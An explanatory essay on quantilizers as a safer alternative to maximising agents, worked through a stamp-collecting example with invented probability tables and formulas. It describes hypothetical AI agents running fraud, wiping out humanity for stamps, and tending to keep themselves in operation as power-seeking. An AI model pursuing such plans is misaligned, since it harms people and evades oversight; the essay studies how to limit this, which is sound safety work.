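# Why a quantilizer avoids some of a human imitator's mistakes: the stamp-collecting example

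## The stamp collector, the human imitator and the quantilizer

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent, a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. It starts from the actions a person might take in the same position, ranks them by how well they should serve the goal, and picks one at random from the top of the ranking. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit studying AI safety theory, introduced the idea in 2015 as an alternative to agents that search for the best possible action.

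An agent that simply copies a person bungles tasks as often as the person does. A quantilizer avoids many of these failures because it ranks actions by score, and a bungled attempt usually scores badly. It is less clear that this makes the quantilizer safer than the copy, since some of the things people do wrong score very well.

Stamp collecting is a good test case because the goal is harmless. Suppose a collector connects an AI to the internet, asks it for stamps and lets it run for a year. The AI can bid in auctions, order from dealers and write to other collectors. It can also send anything else a computer can, including viruses.

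### The maximiser

To turn the request into a design, the collector needs a way to score outcomes. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number. The obvious choice is the number of stamps the collector owns at the end of the year, and this is the agent's stated utility. It leaves out nearly everything else the collector cares about, such as money, the law and other people's survival. A plan's hidden cost is the harm it does that the stamp count ignores, and its true value is its stated utility minus its hidden cost.

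Plans rarely have certain results, so the agent compares them by expected utility, which is the average number of stamps over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bid with a 60% chance of winning a lot of 20 stamps has an expected utility of 12. An order to a dealer who always delivers 15 stamps has an expected utility of 15, so it ranks higher even though the bid could bring in more. Utility here depends on the number of stamps in the world. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) uses the example of a stamp-collecting robot to argue that it is a fallacy to suppose such an agent merely tries to raise an internal stamp counter.

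A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nick Hay, a computer scientist, described one in *The Stamp Collecting Device*, a short piece that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes at length. Hay's device runs for a year and exchanges packets of data with the internet. For every possible sequence of packets it could send, it uses a model of the universe to simulate the final state of the world and count the stamps. It then sends the sequence with the highest count. Some sequences make ordinary purchases and others infect the internet, but the device compares them only by the number of stamps. In Hay's story, the collector switches the device on, and the world fills with stamps and stops.

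The device only selects the output that leads to the most stamps. Hay anticipates the objection that such a capable device would realise what the collector had in mind, or would settle for 170,000 stamps. Hay replies that the reader already has the complete design, and no step in it does either.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, told a version of the story on the YouTube channel Computerphile. TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020) dates the episode to 17 June 2015. In the retelling by Dalcol (2021), a critic of the thought experiment, the AI could get 20 stamps by outbidding someone on eBay, but cleverer plans bring in more. If the plan that yields the most stamps is to wipe out humanity and turn people's atoms into stamps, the AI carries it out.

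The story is highly idealised. No real system could simulate every sequence of packets, and a maximiser with a poor model of the world or few options might only bid on eBay. But the more plans an agent can evaluate accurately, the more likely it is that the highest-ranked plan is something the collector never thought to forbid.

### The imitator

One response is to copy people instead of searching. Suppose we gave a person the same task and the same internet connection many times and recorded what happened. Most attempts would be ordinary, such as searching an auction site, emailing a dealer or visiting a collectors' forum. A few would go wrong because the person mistyped an address, fell for a scam or misremembered a card number. Very occasionally, someone might steal. The probabilities of all these actions make up the base distribution, written D. An imitator draws one action from D, so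 it chooses each action as often as people do.

This makes the imitator about as safe as a person with the same task and means. If one person in a million would respond to the request by writing a virus, the imitator writes a virus one time in a million. It is also about as limited as a person. Ryan Carey points out in *When to use quantilization* that projects to imitate human reasoning are safe in theory but can basically yield only a faster thinker, not a better one. The imitator is also as error-prone as a person. If 3% of people would get the card number wrong, the imitator gets it wrong 3% of the time. It does so even when it has enough information to predict that the payment will fail, because nothing in its design uses that prediction.

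What "as safe as a person" means depends on the person. Dalcol objects that the murderous stamp collector, usually presented as a warning about inhuman minds, closely resembles some human ones, since colonial powers committed genocides to maximise sugar. On this view, a proposal to patch an AI with human-like decisions has to specify which human. This is a strong objection to any loose appeal to human behaviour as a standard of safety. A base distribution built from careful hobbyists differs from one built from swindlers, and neither tells us much about how people would behave with powers that no person has had. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, raises a similar difficulty about where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. The stamp example mostly sets this aside by assuming an ordinary collector with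 ordinary means.

### The quantilizer

Taylor started from the gap between what operators write down and what they care about. The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprinted in November 2015, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. Listing every such side effect in advance looks hopeless. But people who trade stocks seldom crash the market, so their behaviour carries information that the utility function lacks. A quantilizer uses the utility function to find plans that work, possibly better than a typical person's, while the base distribution steers it away from plans that people would find bizarre. MIRI calls the result a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

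In the stamp task, a quantilizer starts with the plans a person might try and their probabilities in D. It works out the expected number of stamps for each plan and sorts the plans from most stamps to fewest. It then goes down the list, adding up the probabilities until the total reaches a chosen fraction q. It discards everything below that point and picks at random from the remaining plans, in proportion to their probabilities in D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of what people would do, measured by probability, which may be far more or far less than a tenth of the plans on the list.

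Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version for a finite list of actions. Number the actions so that expected utility never falls as the number rises, $U(a_1) \le \dots \le U(a_n)$, and let $i_q$ be the action at the cutoff. The quantilizer then chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$
Q_q(a_i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{D(a_i)}{q} & \text{if } i > i_q \\[2ex] 1 - \displaystyle\sum_{j > i_q} \dfrac{D(a_j)}{q} & \text{if } i = i_q \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } i < i_q \end{cases}
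$$

Actions above the cutoff become 1/q times as likely as they were in D, and actions below it get zero probability. The middle line covers an action that straddles the cutoff, which gets whatever probability is left. Suppose q is 0.1, the best plan has a probability of 6% in D and the next best has 10%. The best plan's probability rises tenfold to 60%. Only 4 of the second plan's 10 percentage points fit into the top tenth, so it gets the remaining 40%.

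Under this formula, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action, and Taylor derives guarantees about harm from this bound. The ranking determines only which plans stay in. A plan that brings in a million stamps gets the same tenfold increase in probability as a plan that barely clears the cutoff, so an outlandish plan that was very rare in D remains rare.

At q = 1, every action keeps its probability in D, so the quantilizer is exactly the imitator. As q shrinks, the agent chooses among fewer actions. Once q is no larger than the probability of the best action in D, that action fills the whole top fraction and the agent picks it every time (assuming no other action ties with it).

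Even then the agent need not be a maximiser of Hay's kind. It chooses the best plan that D gives nonzero probability, so if no person would ever send the packets that fill the world with stamps, the agent won't send them at any q. This protection depends on where D comes from. A statistical model of human behaviour may well give every possible sequence some tiny probability, and in that case a small enough q does turn the agent into Hay's maximiser.

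D must also contain more than one plan for the ranking to affect the choice. If a very good predictor assigned probability 1 to the collector placing one particular order, D would contain only that plan, and the quantilizer would behave like the imitator whatever the value of q.

In the stamp example, buying 15 stamps and stealing 15 stamps have the same stated utility. Carey, following Taylor, allows tied options to be ranked in any order, so if the cutoff falls between these two, an arbitrary choice could determine whether the agent buys or steals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which uses quantilizers as one example in a broader study of decision-making procedures, instead divides the probability among tied options in proportion to the base distribution. This rule seems better for the stamp collector because it keeps theft as rare relative to purchase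 as it was among people.

### Why choose at random?

*Embedded Agency* explains the random choice with a heap of apples. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, someone who takes an apple at random will very probably get a good one. Someone who searches hard for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test may end up choosing only among bad ones. The paper also warns that the accepted level of risk works like a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance, but the danger grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. For a quantilizer, turning up the knob means lowering q.

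A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold, might seem simpler, but with a target of 100 stamps it could still build a stamp maximiser and let it loose. That plan would also bring in at least 100 stamps, and nothing in the satisficer's rule counts against it. MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise that can avoid this problem. If the base distribution treats handing the task to a maximiser as bizarre, the quantilizer will rarely do it. *Embedded Agency* points out a remaining weakness, which is that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its own procedure when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's argument also depends on the assumption that people seldom delegate in this way. It is no longer odd for a person to leave a purchase to software, although leaving it to software of unlimited power still would be.

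Taylor's first post on quantilizers appeared on 28 September 2015, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Quantilization*. The paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, was part of a workshop on AI, ethics and society that rankdblp places in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. Miles later explained quantilizers in a video too. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, which answers a question about that video, says a quantilizer "isn't really something you can actually build", since no system could calculate the expected utility of every possible action. The idea is useful because people can prove things about it and practical systems may approximate it.

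A quantilizer avoids the collector's mistake of misremembering a card number. The payment fails and no stamps arrive, so the plan ranks at the bottom, where a quantilizer with a modest q never samples. But a person might also, in a weak moment, spend the family's savings on a warehouse full of stamps. That mistake is worse, yet it ranks near the top. The ranking therefore removes human mistakes that yield few stamps, but it can leave in place, or make likelier, those that yield many.

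## How ranking by expected stamps removes failed purchases

Whether a quantilizer repeats the card-number mistake depends on where that mistake ranks by expected stamps. Suppose a person getting stamps for the collector would follow one of five plans. They might type the wrong card number and get nothing. They might make a poor purchase, such as an overpriced packet of 10 stamps, or an ordinary purchase of 100. They might buy 1,000 stamps in bulk from a retiring dealer. Very rarely, they might run a harmful scheme, such as a fraud that tricks thousands of collectors into mailing in their albums, which brings in 100,000 stamps.

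The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that each plan runs once, with no retry. This makes the card error look worse than it is in practice, since most shoppers whose payment fails type the number again.

| Plan (invented figures) | Probability for a person (D) | Expected stamps | Part of D inside the top 10% | Probability for the quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful scheme | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
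| Bulk purchase | 19.9% | 1,000 | 9.9% | 99% |
| Ordinary purchase | 50% | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Poor purchase | 20% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong card number | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

We can derive the last column by imagining 1,000 people who each take on the task. On average, 100 of them type the wrong card number, 200 make a poor purchase, 500 make an ordinary one, 199 buy in bulk and one runs the harmful scheme. If we rank them from most stamps to fewest, the quantilizer at q = 0.1 keeps the first 100, who are the schemer and 99 of the bulk buyers. It then picks one of them at random and does what that person would do.

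The quantilizer buys in bulk 99% of the time and runs the harmful scheme 1% of the time, up from 0.1% for a person. It never types the wrong card number, because the people who made that mistake rank last by expected stamps, with 800 others between them and the cutoff.

The formal definition from Carey gives the same result. It sets the cutoff at the smallest number of stamps M that a person exceeds with probability q or less:

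$$
M_q = \min\{M : P(U > M) \le q\}
$$

A person gets more than 100 stamps 20% of the time and more than 1,000 only 0.1% of the time. Since q = 0.1 keeps only the top 10%, the cutoff is 1,000 stamps, and the bulk purchase is at that cutoff. The harmful scheme is above it, so its probability rises to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The bulk purchase gets the remaining 0.99, which is only about five times its original probability, because only half of that probability fits into the top 10%.

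In practice, the bulk purchase would be many different purchases from many dealers. If they all tied in expected stamps, Carey's rule could drop about half of them, while the rule in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* would keep them all and make each about five times as likely. Both rules exclude the card errors, which fall far below the cutoff.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that expands on part of Taylor's paper, proposes building a quantilizer by conditioning a generative model (a statistical model that produces new examples like the ones it learned from) and then sampling from it. In the stamp task, the model would produce plans that people might follow, and the condition would be that the plan falls in the top tenth. Keeping the top tenth and rescaling is then the usual rule for conditional probability. Given the condition, the probability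 of a bulk purchase is 9.9% divided by 10%, or 99%, and the probability of a card error is zero divided by 10%, or zero.

### How many stamps the agents get

The imitator's expected number of stamps is the average over its five plans:

$$
0.1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 100 + 0.199 \times 1{,}000 + 0.001 \times 100{,}000 = 351
$$

The quantilizer gets 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,990 stamps on average. A maximiser choosing among the same five plans would run the harmful scheme every time and get 100,000.

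About half of the quantilizer's average of 1,990 stamps comes from the 1% chance of the harmful scheme. On a normal day, the collector gets 1,000 stamps, while the imitator's most common result is 100.

Removing card errors accounts for very little of the improvement. An imitator that never mistyped a card number but otherwise behaved as people do would average 390 stamps instead of 351. The quantilizer does much better because it also drops poor purchases and even ordinary ones, which people make half the time. The ranking removes any action expected to bring in few stamps, whether or not anyone would call it a mistake. A collector with a small budget might have preferred the ordinary purchase.

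If the collector only wants to be rid of the card errors, a much milder setting will do. Since 90% of people do something that beats a failed payment, a card error gets into the kept fraction only if q exceeds 0.9. Above that point, its probability is

$$
\frac{q - 0.9}{q}
$$

which is about 5.3% at q = 0.95 and the full 10% at q = 1. At q = 0.9 it is already zero, and no plan has become more than about 1.11 times as likely as it was for a person. So in this example it costs almost nothing in other risks to remove the card errors. The low values of q are there to get more stamps.

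How small q must be to exclude every failure depends on how often people fail. If they fail at a task 40% of the time, q must be 0.6 or less. If they fail 95% of the time, half of the top tenth are failures, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 fails half the time, compared with 95% for an imitator.

### Ranking and random choice

A maximiser never types the wrong card number either. The model in Hay's device would predict that the shop would refuse a wrong number and no stamps would arrive, so the device would pass over that sequence of packets for the same reason the quantilizer does. Both agents rank plans by expected stamps but differ in how they use the ranking.

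We can check this by removing the random choice and the ranking one at a time. An agent that ranked the plans but always took the one at the cutoff would make a bulk purchase every time and never mistype the card number. If the agent instead chose at random but forecast so poorly that it expected 100 stamps from every plan, the ranking would be useless because all five plans would tie. If it then split the probability among them in proportion to D, it would type the wrong card number 10% of the time at every value of q, as an imitator does.

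*When to use quantilization* makes a similar point about the opposite case. If the stated utility is completely flat, an agent might as well imitate humans, because departing from their behaviour carries risk and has no benefit.

As with the heap of apples, the random choice guards against plans that rank high for the wrong reasons. A comment under *When to use quantilization* compares it to hiring a teacher at random from everyone above some performance threshold. The threshold keeps out teachers who perform badly, but not a teacher who has inflated the figures.

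MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to reduce cancer rates. The ranking removes a treatment that does nothing, but it may favour a plan that reduces cancer by giving people some other fatal illness. The protection against that plan is that it is rare in D.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) analyses a simplified agent with the same two parts. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes a reward in each. In some states the reward is corrupt, meaning that the observed reward differs from the true one. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward reaches some threshold, and stays there.

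The threshold removes states that look poor, but it can leave in corrupt states that look excellent. Picking at random from what remains helps avoid these, provided that genuinely good states far outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent's average loss over time, compared with the best it could have done, gets close to zero when corrupt states are a small fraction of the total. Their agent picks uniformly among states and uses no human demonstrations, so the result applies only loosely to the stamp collector, where bad plans must be rare among people instead of corrupt states being rare among all states.

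The paper also discusses Quicksort, a simple sorting algorithm that is fast when its input arrives in random order. In many situations that isn't a safe assumption, so programmers often add randomness of their own to ensure that no particular input is reliably slow. In both cases the randomness guards against an unlucky arrangement, but it doesn't sort the list or remove the failed payments.

### What the agent has to predict

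In the table, we assume the agent can tell a wrong card number from a right one. To do this, a quantilizer needs a model of the world, just as Hay's device does. A quantilizer that can't predict that a payment will fail has no reason to rank that payment low.

The table shows the easy case, in which the agent has the card number on file. Each string of digits it could type is a separate action. A person types the right string 90% of the time, and the other 10% is spread over wrong strings, such as one with two digits swapped or the number of an old card. The agent compares each string with the number on file, predicts that the bank will refuse all but the right one, and ranks the rest last, with zero expected stamps.

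Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which a simple formula computes from the others. The check catches any single wrong digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits. So even without the file or the right number, an agent that knows the formula can predict that many misremembered numbers will fail.

Now suppose the agent has nothing else to go on. Two strings that both pass the check look equally good to it, and it cannot rank one guess above the other. (An agent that could predict the collector's typing digit by digit would hardly be this ignorant, since the string it considered most likely would probably be the right one.)

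An agent that doesn't know the card number can still rank methods of entering it. Suppose the purchase is a lot of 1,000 stamps. Typing the number from memory works 90% of the time, so its expected utility is 900 stamps. Reading the number off the card works 99.9% of the time, for an expected 999, so the agent ranks it higher. A practical system would probably have to rank methods instead of individual strings, since there are 10 quadrillion strings of 16 digits, far too many to evaluate one by one.

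The filter is weaker when the agent can only compare methods than it was in the table, where q = 0.9 was enough to remove every card error. Suppose that 80% of people type from memory and 20% read the card. An imitator fails about 8% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always reads the card and fails 0.1% of the time. But at q = 0.5, most of the top half consists of people who type from memory, so the quantilizer fails about 6% of the time. To remove the memory errors, it must discard everyone who types from memory, including the large majority who would have remembered correctly, and this requires a q of 0.2 or lower.

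Ranking by expected stamps also helps only if at least some people use the better method. If nobody would ever think to read the card, reading it has zero probability in D, and the quantilizer fails 10% of the time at every q. A maximiser that searched beyond human behaviour could find the better method.

### Ranking by forecasts and ranking by results

The card example depends on ranking plans by expected utility, which can differ from the score a plan actually obtains. Carey describes a version of quantilization in which the agent ranks recorded human attempts by the score each one obtained and imitates only the best. This is the same filter when the plans' results are certain, but it can be much weaker when luck is involved.

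Take 1,000 recorded attempts to buy the lot of 1,000 stamps. In 800 of them the person typed from memory, and 80 of these failed. In the other 200 the person read the card, and practically all of these succeeded. An agent that ranks the records by stamps obtained will drop the 80 failures. The roughly 920 successes all tie at 1,000 stamps, and in 78% of them the person typed from memory and happened to be right. If the agent learns its method from these records and uses it with a new card, it will type from memory 78% of the time and fail about 7.9% of the time. A plain imitator fails 8.0% of the time, so the filtering barely reduces the failure rate.

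The remedy is to estimate how well each method does on average. Everitt and colleagues suggest something like this for environments where rewards vary by chance. Their agent revisits every state many times, until its estimate of the expected reward in each is precise enough. The stamp collector could need many purchases to do this. After ten purchases from memory, there is still a 35% chance that none has failed, in which case remembering looks as good as reading the card. After 30 purchases, the chance is about 4%.

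### When the forecasts are wrong

Errors in the agent's own predictions directly affect the ranking. (Errors in its model of how people behave are a separate problem because they change D.) If the agent wrongly predicts that a payment will fail, it drops a good plan and usually loses only some stamps. Wrongly predicting that a payment will succeed is more serious.

Suppose that 1% of the people in the table, instead of making an ordinary purchase, send money to a fake dealer who advertises 5,000 stamps and delivers none. If the agent recognizes the fraud, it expects zero stamps from this plan and discards it along with the card errors. If the agent believes the advert, it ranks the plan above every bulk purchase. At q = 0.1, it then pays the fake dealer 10% of the time, ten times as often as a person would.

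If 10% of people fell for the advert, purchases from the fake dealer would make up nearly all of the top tenth. The quantilizer would pay him and end up with nothing 99% of the time. The imitator would end up with nothing 20% of the time, including its card errors. So a quantilizer that shares a common human misconception can fail far more often than an imitator of the people who hold it.

An agent that selects options by an imperfect estimate tends to select the ones whose value it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. It affects a maximiser more than a quantilizer. If we leave the harmful scheme out of the example, a maximiser that believed the advert would pay the fake dealer every time, even if only one person in a million would have done so. An imitator is unaffected because it doesn't use the estimates.

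Perfect forecasts would not remove every failed purchase either, because the agent ranks plans by average yield and a plan that usually fails can have a high average. Suppose 5% of people, again taken from the ordinary buyers, enter a prize draw with a 1% chance of winning 200,000 stamps. The draw yields 2,000 stamps on average, twice as many as a bulk purchase. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer enters the draw half the time, so it gets no stamps in about 49.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the imitator.

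This is correct by the stated utility, because the draw brings in more stamps on average. A collector who prefers the sure 1,000 has to change the score, for example by ignoring any stamps beyond the first 1,000. The draw is then worth 10 expected stamps, the same as a poor purchase, and drops out of the top tenth.

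## How the utility function changes the worst outcomes

If the score ignores stamps beyond the first 1,000, the quantilizer stays out of the prize draw, even though the people in D and the value of q don't change. Other changes to the score can matter much more. Depending on what the collector asks for, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may run the harmful scheme ten times as often as a person or never, and may type the wrong card number every time or never.

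The "worst case" could mean the fewest stamps an agent might bring in, the most harmful plan it might choose, or the probability that it chooses that plan. These measures rank the agents differently in the base table, where the stated utility is the number of stamps.

| Agent | Fewest stamps expected from any plan it might choose | Most harmful plan it might choose | Probability of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
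| Imitator | 0 | Harmful scheme | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 1,000 | Harmful scheme | 1% |
| Maximiser (same five plans) | 100,000 | Harmful scheme | 100% |

The maximiser does best and the imitator worst when they are ranked by the fewest stamps each might collect, but the order reverses when they are ranked by how likely each is to carry out the harmful scheme. A collector who only worries about getting no stamps should therefore prefer the quantilizer to the imitator, but the people whose albums the scheme would take should prefer the imitator.

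The most harmful plan is the same for all three agents here. A quantilizer can drop plans from D but can't add any, so its most harmful plan is never worse than the imitator's. It can be less harmful if the worst thing a person might do also loses stamps. For example, someone might leave a candle burning beside the collector's albums. A fire ranks below even a failed payment, so almost any q below 1 excludes it.

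### The multiplier for a mistake

We can work out how quantilization changes the probability of any particular mistake. Call the mistake B and let D(B) be the probability that a person makes it. B may include many plans, such as every way of getting the card number wrong, and some of these may rank above the cutoff while others rank below it. Let s be the share of B's probability that makes the cut. The quantilizer discards the rest and divides what remains by q, so its probability of making the mistake is

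$$
Q_q(B) = D(B) \times \frac{s}{q}
$$

The multiplier is s/q. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 make some mistake, and five of those 20 are among the 100 people who get the most stamps. Then s is 0.25, the multiplier at q = 0.1 is 2.5, and the mistake's probability rises from 2% to 5%. The multiplier is therefore the rate of the mistake among the most successful people divided by its rate among everyone.

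Since s lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1/q. Carey proves the upper limit for single actions, and it also holds for a group of them. A common mistake can't reach this limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%. If 20% of people make a mistake, it can become at most five times as likely, however small q is.

When the mistake is unrelated to stamps, people in the top tenth make it as often as everyone else, so s equals q and the multiplier is 1.

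The plans' multipliers average to 1 when weighted by D, so the quantilizer cannot make some plans rarer without making others more common. In the base table at q = 0.1, it drops plans that make up 80% of D, so the remaining 20% become five times as likely on average.

Lowering q can make a mistake more likely before eliminating it. An overpriced packet of 10 stamps has a probability of 20% at q = 1. This rises to 22.2% at q = 0.9, where the card errors have just disappeared, then falls to 12.5% at q = 0.8 and zero at q = 0.7. The harmful scheme is at the top of the ranking, so it becomes more likely as q falls. Its probability is 0.14% at q = 0.7, 1% at q = 0.1, 10% at q = 0.01 and 100% at q = 0.001. At q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the scheme is 10 and 100 times as likely as at q = 1. MIRI reports these same multiples as the largest possible increases in expected cost at those settings.

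### Four human mistakes

We can add some mistakes to the base table, again with invented frequencies. Some of the people who get no stamps (0.5% of everyone) post a photo of the collector's card on a public forum to ask why it doesn't work, then give up. Under every plan, 2% of people spill coffee on the desk. One bulk buyer in 100 types an extra zero, orders 10,000 stamps instead of 1,000 and spends the family's savings. The harmful scheme is unchanged.

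| Mistake | Probability for a person | Share that makes the cut | Multiplier | Probability for the quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting the card details and buying nothing | 0.5% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Spilling coffee | 2% | 10% | 1 | 2% |
| Ordering 10,000 stamps by accident | 0.2% | 100% | 10 | 2% |
| Harmful scheme | 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 1% |

Posting the card details could cost the collector a great deal, but the stated utility function doesn't count that cost. The quantilizer rules out this plan only because it brings in no stamps. If the person had instead sent the photo to a dealer who took the payment and delivered 1,000 stamps, the plan would rank with the bulk purchases and could become about five times as likely.

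The accidental order and the fraud get the same multiplier because the ranking uses only the expected number of stamps, regardless of whether the person meant to do harm. How the rest of the world responds can also affect the ranking. If the bank refuses any payment above a certain limit and the agent can predict this, the accidental order drops to the bottom because the purchase would fail.

The spilled coffee stands for any clumsiness that doesn't affect the purchase, since software can't literally spill coffee. Its probability stays the same only if it is unrelated to stamps. Suppose a spill has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the keyboard before the order goes through. A bulk purchase with a spill is then worth 999 expected stamps instead of 1,000. The purchases without spills more than fill the top tenth, so the chance of a spill drops from 2% to well under 0.1%. The drop is this large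 because the table assumes that all bulk purchases are otherwise identical. If purchases came in many different sizes, losing one expected stamp would move a plan only a few places down the ranking.

The same rule applies to good habits that the score omits. Suppose one lot in 100 is stolen. Half of the bulk buyers ask the dealer for proof of ownership and turn down the stolen lots, so they expect 990 stamps. The other half never ask and expect 1,000. The buyers who don't ask make up 9.95% of D, and together with the harmful scheme they exactly fill the top tenth. The quantilizer therefore never asks for proof. Its chance of buying a stolen lot in bulk is about 1%, compared with about 0.1% for the imitator.

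This is still within the tenfold limit, but a precaution is easily lost because the ranking selects against any scruple that reduces the number of stamps.

### Penalties for harm

The multipliers depend on how the stated utility ranks the plans. The next table keeps the original five plans and q = 0.1 but changes the stated utility. Plans that tie at the cutoff share the probability in proportion to D.

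| Stated utility | Wrong card number | Harmful scheme | Fewest stamps expected from any possible plan | Average stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stamps | 0% | 1% | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| Stamps minus a large penalty for the scheme | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stamps, up to a cap of 100 | 0% | 0.14% | 100 | 499 |
| The same score for every plan | 10% | 0.1% | 0 | 351 |
| Fewer stamps are better | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

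With a large penalty for the harmful scheme, the quantilizer makes a bulk purchase every time. It does better than the imitator by every measure of the worst case, because the imitator doesn't use the score and still runs the scheme one time in 1,000. The penalty also removes the 990 stamps that the extra risk of fraud added on average.

The quantilizer uses a plan's score only to rank it, so a penalty that reflects most of the harm can fail to change the plan's probability. If the collector subtracts 98,000 from the scheme's score, the scheme still ranks first with 2,000, and its probability is still 1%. With a penalty of 99,000, it ties with the bulk purchases and its probability falls to 0.5%. With any larger penalty, its probability falls to zero.

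The agent must also predict the harm. If it assigns the scheme only a 10% chance of hurting anyone, it counts a tenth of the penalty, so the full penalty would have to exceed 990,000 stamps. A poorly chosen penalty can also favour concealment. If the collector penalises complaints instead of fraud, a fraud that nobody notices keeps its full score.

Penalties work best against harms someone has thought of. The penalty for the scheme doesn't affect the accidental order of 10,000 stamps, which keeps its tenfold increase. The collector could penalise overspending too, but no list of side effects is likely to be complete. A broader penalty might subtract one stamp for every stamp obtained by theft or deception. The harmful scheme would then score zero, and so would many frauds the collector hadn't thought of.

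### Caps on the number of stamps

Capping the utility function doesn't require the designer to list harms. If the collector has no use for more than 100 stamps, the harmful scheme, the bulk purchase and the ordinary purchase all score 100. Together they make up 70% of D, so they more than fill the top tenth. If the quantilizer chooses among them in proportion to their probability under D, it picks the scheme with probability 0.1/70, or about 0.14%, the bulk purchase with probability 28.4%, and the ordinary purchase with probability 71.4%.

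Each of the tied plans is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely as it was for a person, so the quantilizer behaves as it would with no cap and q = 0.7. The cap sets an effective minimum for q. Lowering q below 0.7 changes nothing because the tied plans already fill the whole top fraction. A lower cap makes the agent behave more like the imitator.

| Cap | Share of D that reaches the cap | Harmful scheme | Wrong card number | Average stamps |
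|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 0% | 1,990 |
| 1,000 stamps | 20% | 0.5% | 0% | 1,495 |
| 100 stamps | 70% | 0.14% | 0% | 499 |
| 10 stamps | 90% | 0.11% | 0% | 390 |
| 0 stamps | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 351 |

A cap of 10 stamps is enough to remove the card errors, and it raises the probability of the scheme by only a ninth. But no cap in the table makes the scheme less likely than it is for a person, because the scheme always reaches the cap. A cap removes the scheme's advantage but doesn't count anything against it, so the collector needs a penalty to make the agent less likely than a person to commit fraud.

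### Constant and reversed scores

A cap of zero gives every plan the same score, so the quantilizer behaves exactly like the imitator at every value of q. The same thing happened when poor forecasts made all five plans tie, but here the quantilizer may accurately predict that a payment will fail.

If fewer stamps score higher, the 10% of people who type the wrong number rank first. They exactly fill the top tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 types the wrong number every time. At q = 0.2, it does so half the time and otherwise buys the overpriced packet. The q = 0.1 quantilizer gets the fewest stamps of any agent in the comparison, but it never runs the harmful scheme, which ranks last.

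The quantilizer can still do harm, because the people who post the card details on a forum and buy nothing are also in the new top tenth. If they are 0.5% of everyone, the quantilizer exposes the card 5% of the time.

A collector might accidentally give the agent a utility function that favors buying fewer stamps. "Spend as little as possible" does this, since a failed payment costs nothing, and so does an excessive penalty. Suppose that each stamp is worth one point, buying stolen goods carries a penalty of a million points, and the agent estimates that each stamp it buys has a two-in-a-million chance of being stolen. The expected penalty is two points per stamp, so each purchase lowers the expected score by one point. A plan that buys nothing, such as mistyping the card number, therefore scores higher than any plan that buys stamps.

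Reversing the score is one of many ways to assign the same scores to different plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a general result about such reassignments for quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. In the simplest case, one group contains at least n times as many options as another. Then, among all the ways to reassign a given set of scores, at least n times as many make the quantilizer favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one.

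For example, suppose an agent has three equally common plans. One ends with the agent closing its dealer account, and the other two keep the account open. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to the three plans. With q = 1/3, the quantilizer always picks the plan that scores 10, so it keeps the account open under four of the six assignments and closes it under two. The paper is about power-seeking, which roughly means keeping many options available. An agent that stays in operation can usually reach more outcomes than one that shuts down, so most assignments favour staying in operation.

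We can't use this result to estimate how likely the stamp collector's fraud is, because people's plans are far from equally common and the fraud is the rarest in the table. The paper only conjectures an extension to unequal base distributions, which requires every option in the larger group to be at least as probable as every option in the smaller one. The result is more worrying for a quantilizer that starts from random actions than for one that starts from human behaviour.

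### How the agent breaks ties

The results for capped and constant scores assume the proportional rule from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which differs from Carey's formula only for plans exactly at the cutoff. Write $D_{>}$ for the total probability of the plans above the cutoff and $D_{=}$ for the total probability of the plans at it. The quantilizer's probability of choosing a plan a at the cutoff is then

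$$
Q_q(a) = \dfrac{D(a)}{q} \times \dfrac{q - D_{>}}{D_{=}}
$$

The second fraction is the share of the tied plans' probability that fits in what remains of the top q. With the cap of 100 stamps, no plan is above the cutoff, so $D_{>}$ is 0 and $D_{=}$ is 0.7. The q's then cancel, and each tied plan's probability is D(a)/0.7, so the agent is the same for every q up to 0.7.

Under Carey's rule, the result depends on the order in which the agent lists the tied plans. If the bulk purchases come first, they fill the top tenth and the scheme's probability is zero. If the scheme comes first, its probability is 1%, the same as without the cap. The scheme could easily come first in a program that breaks ties by the uncapped number of stamps.

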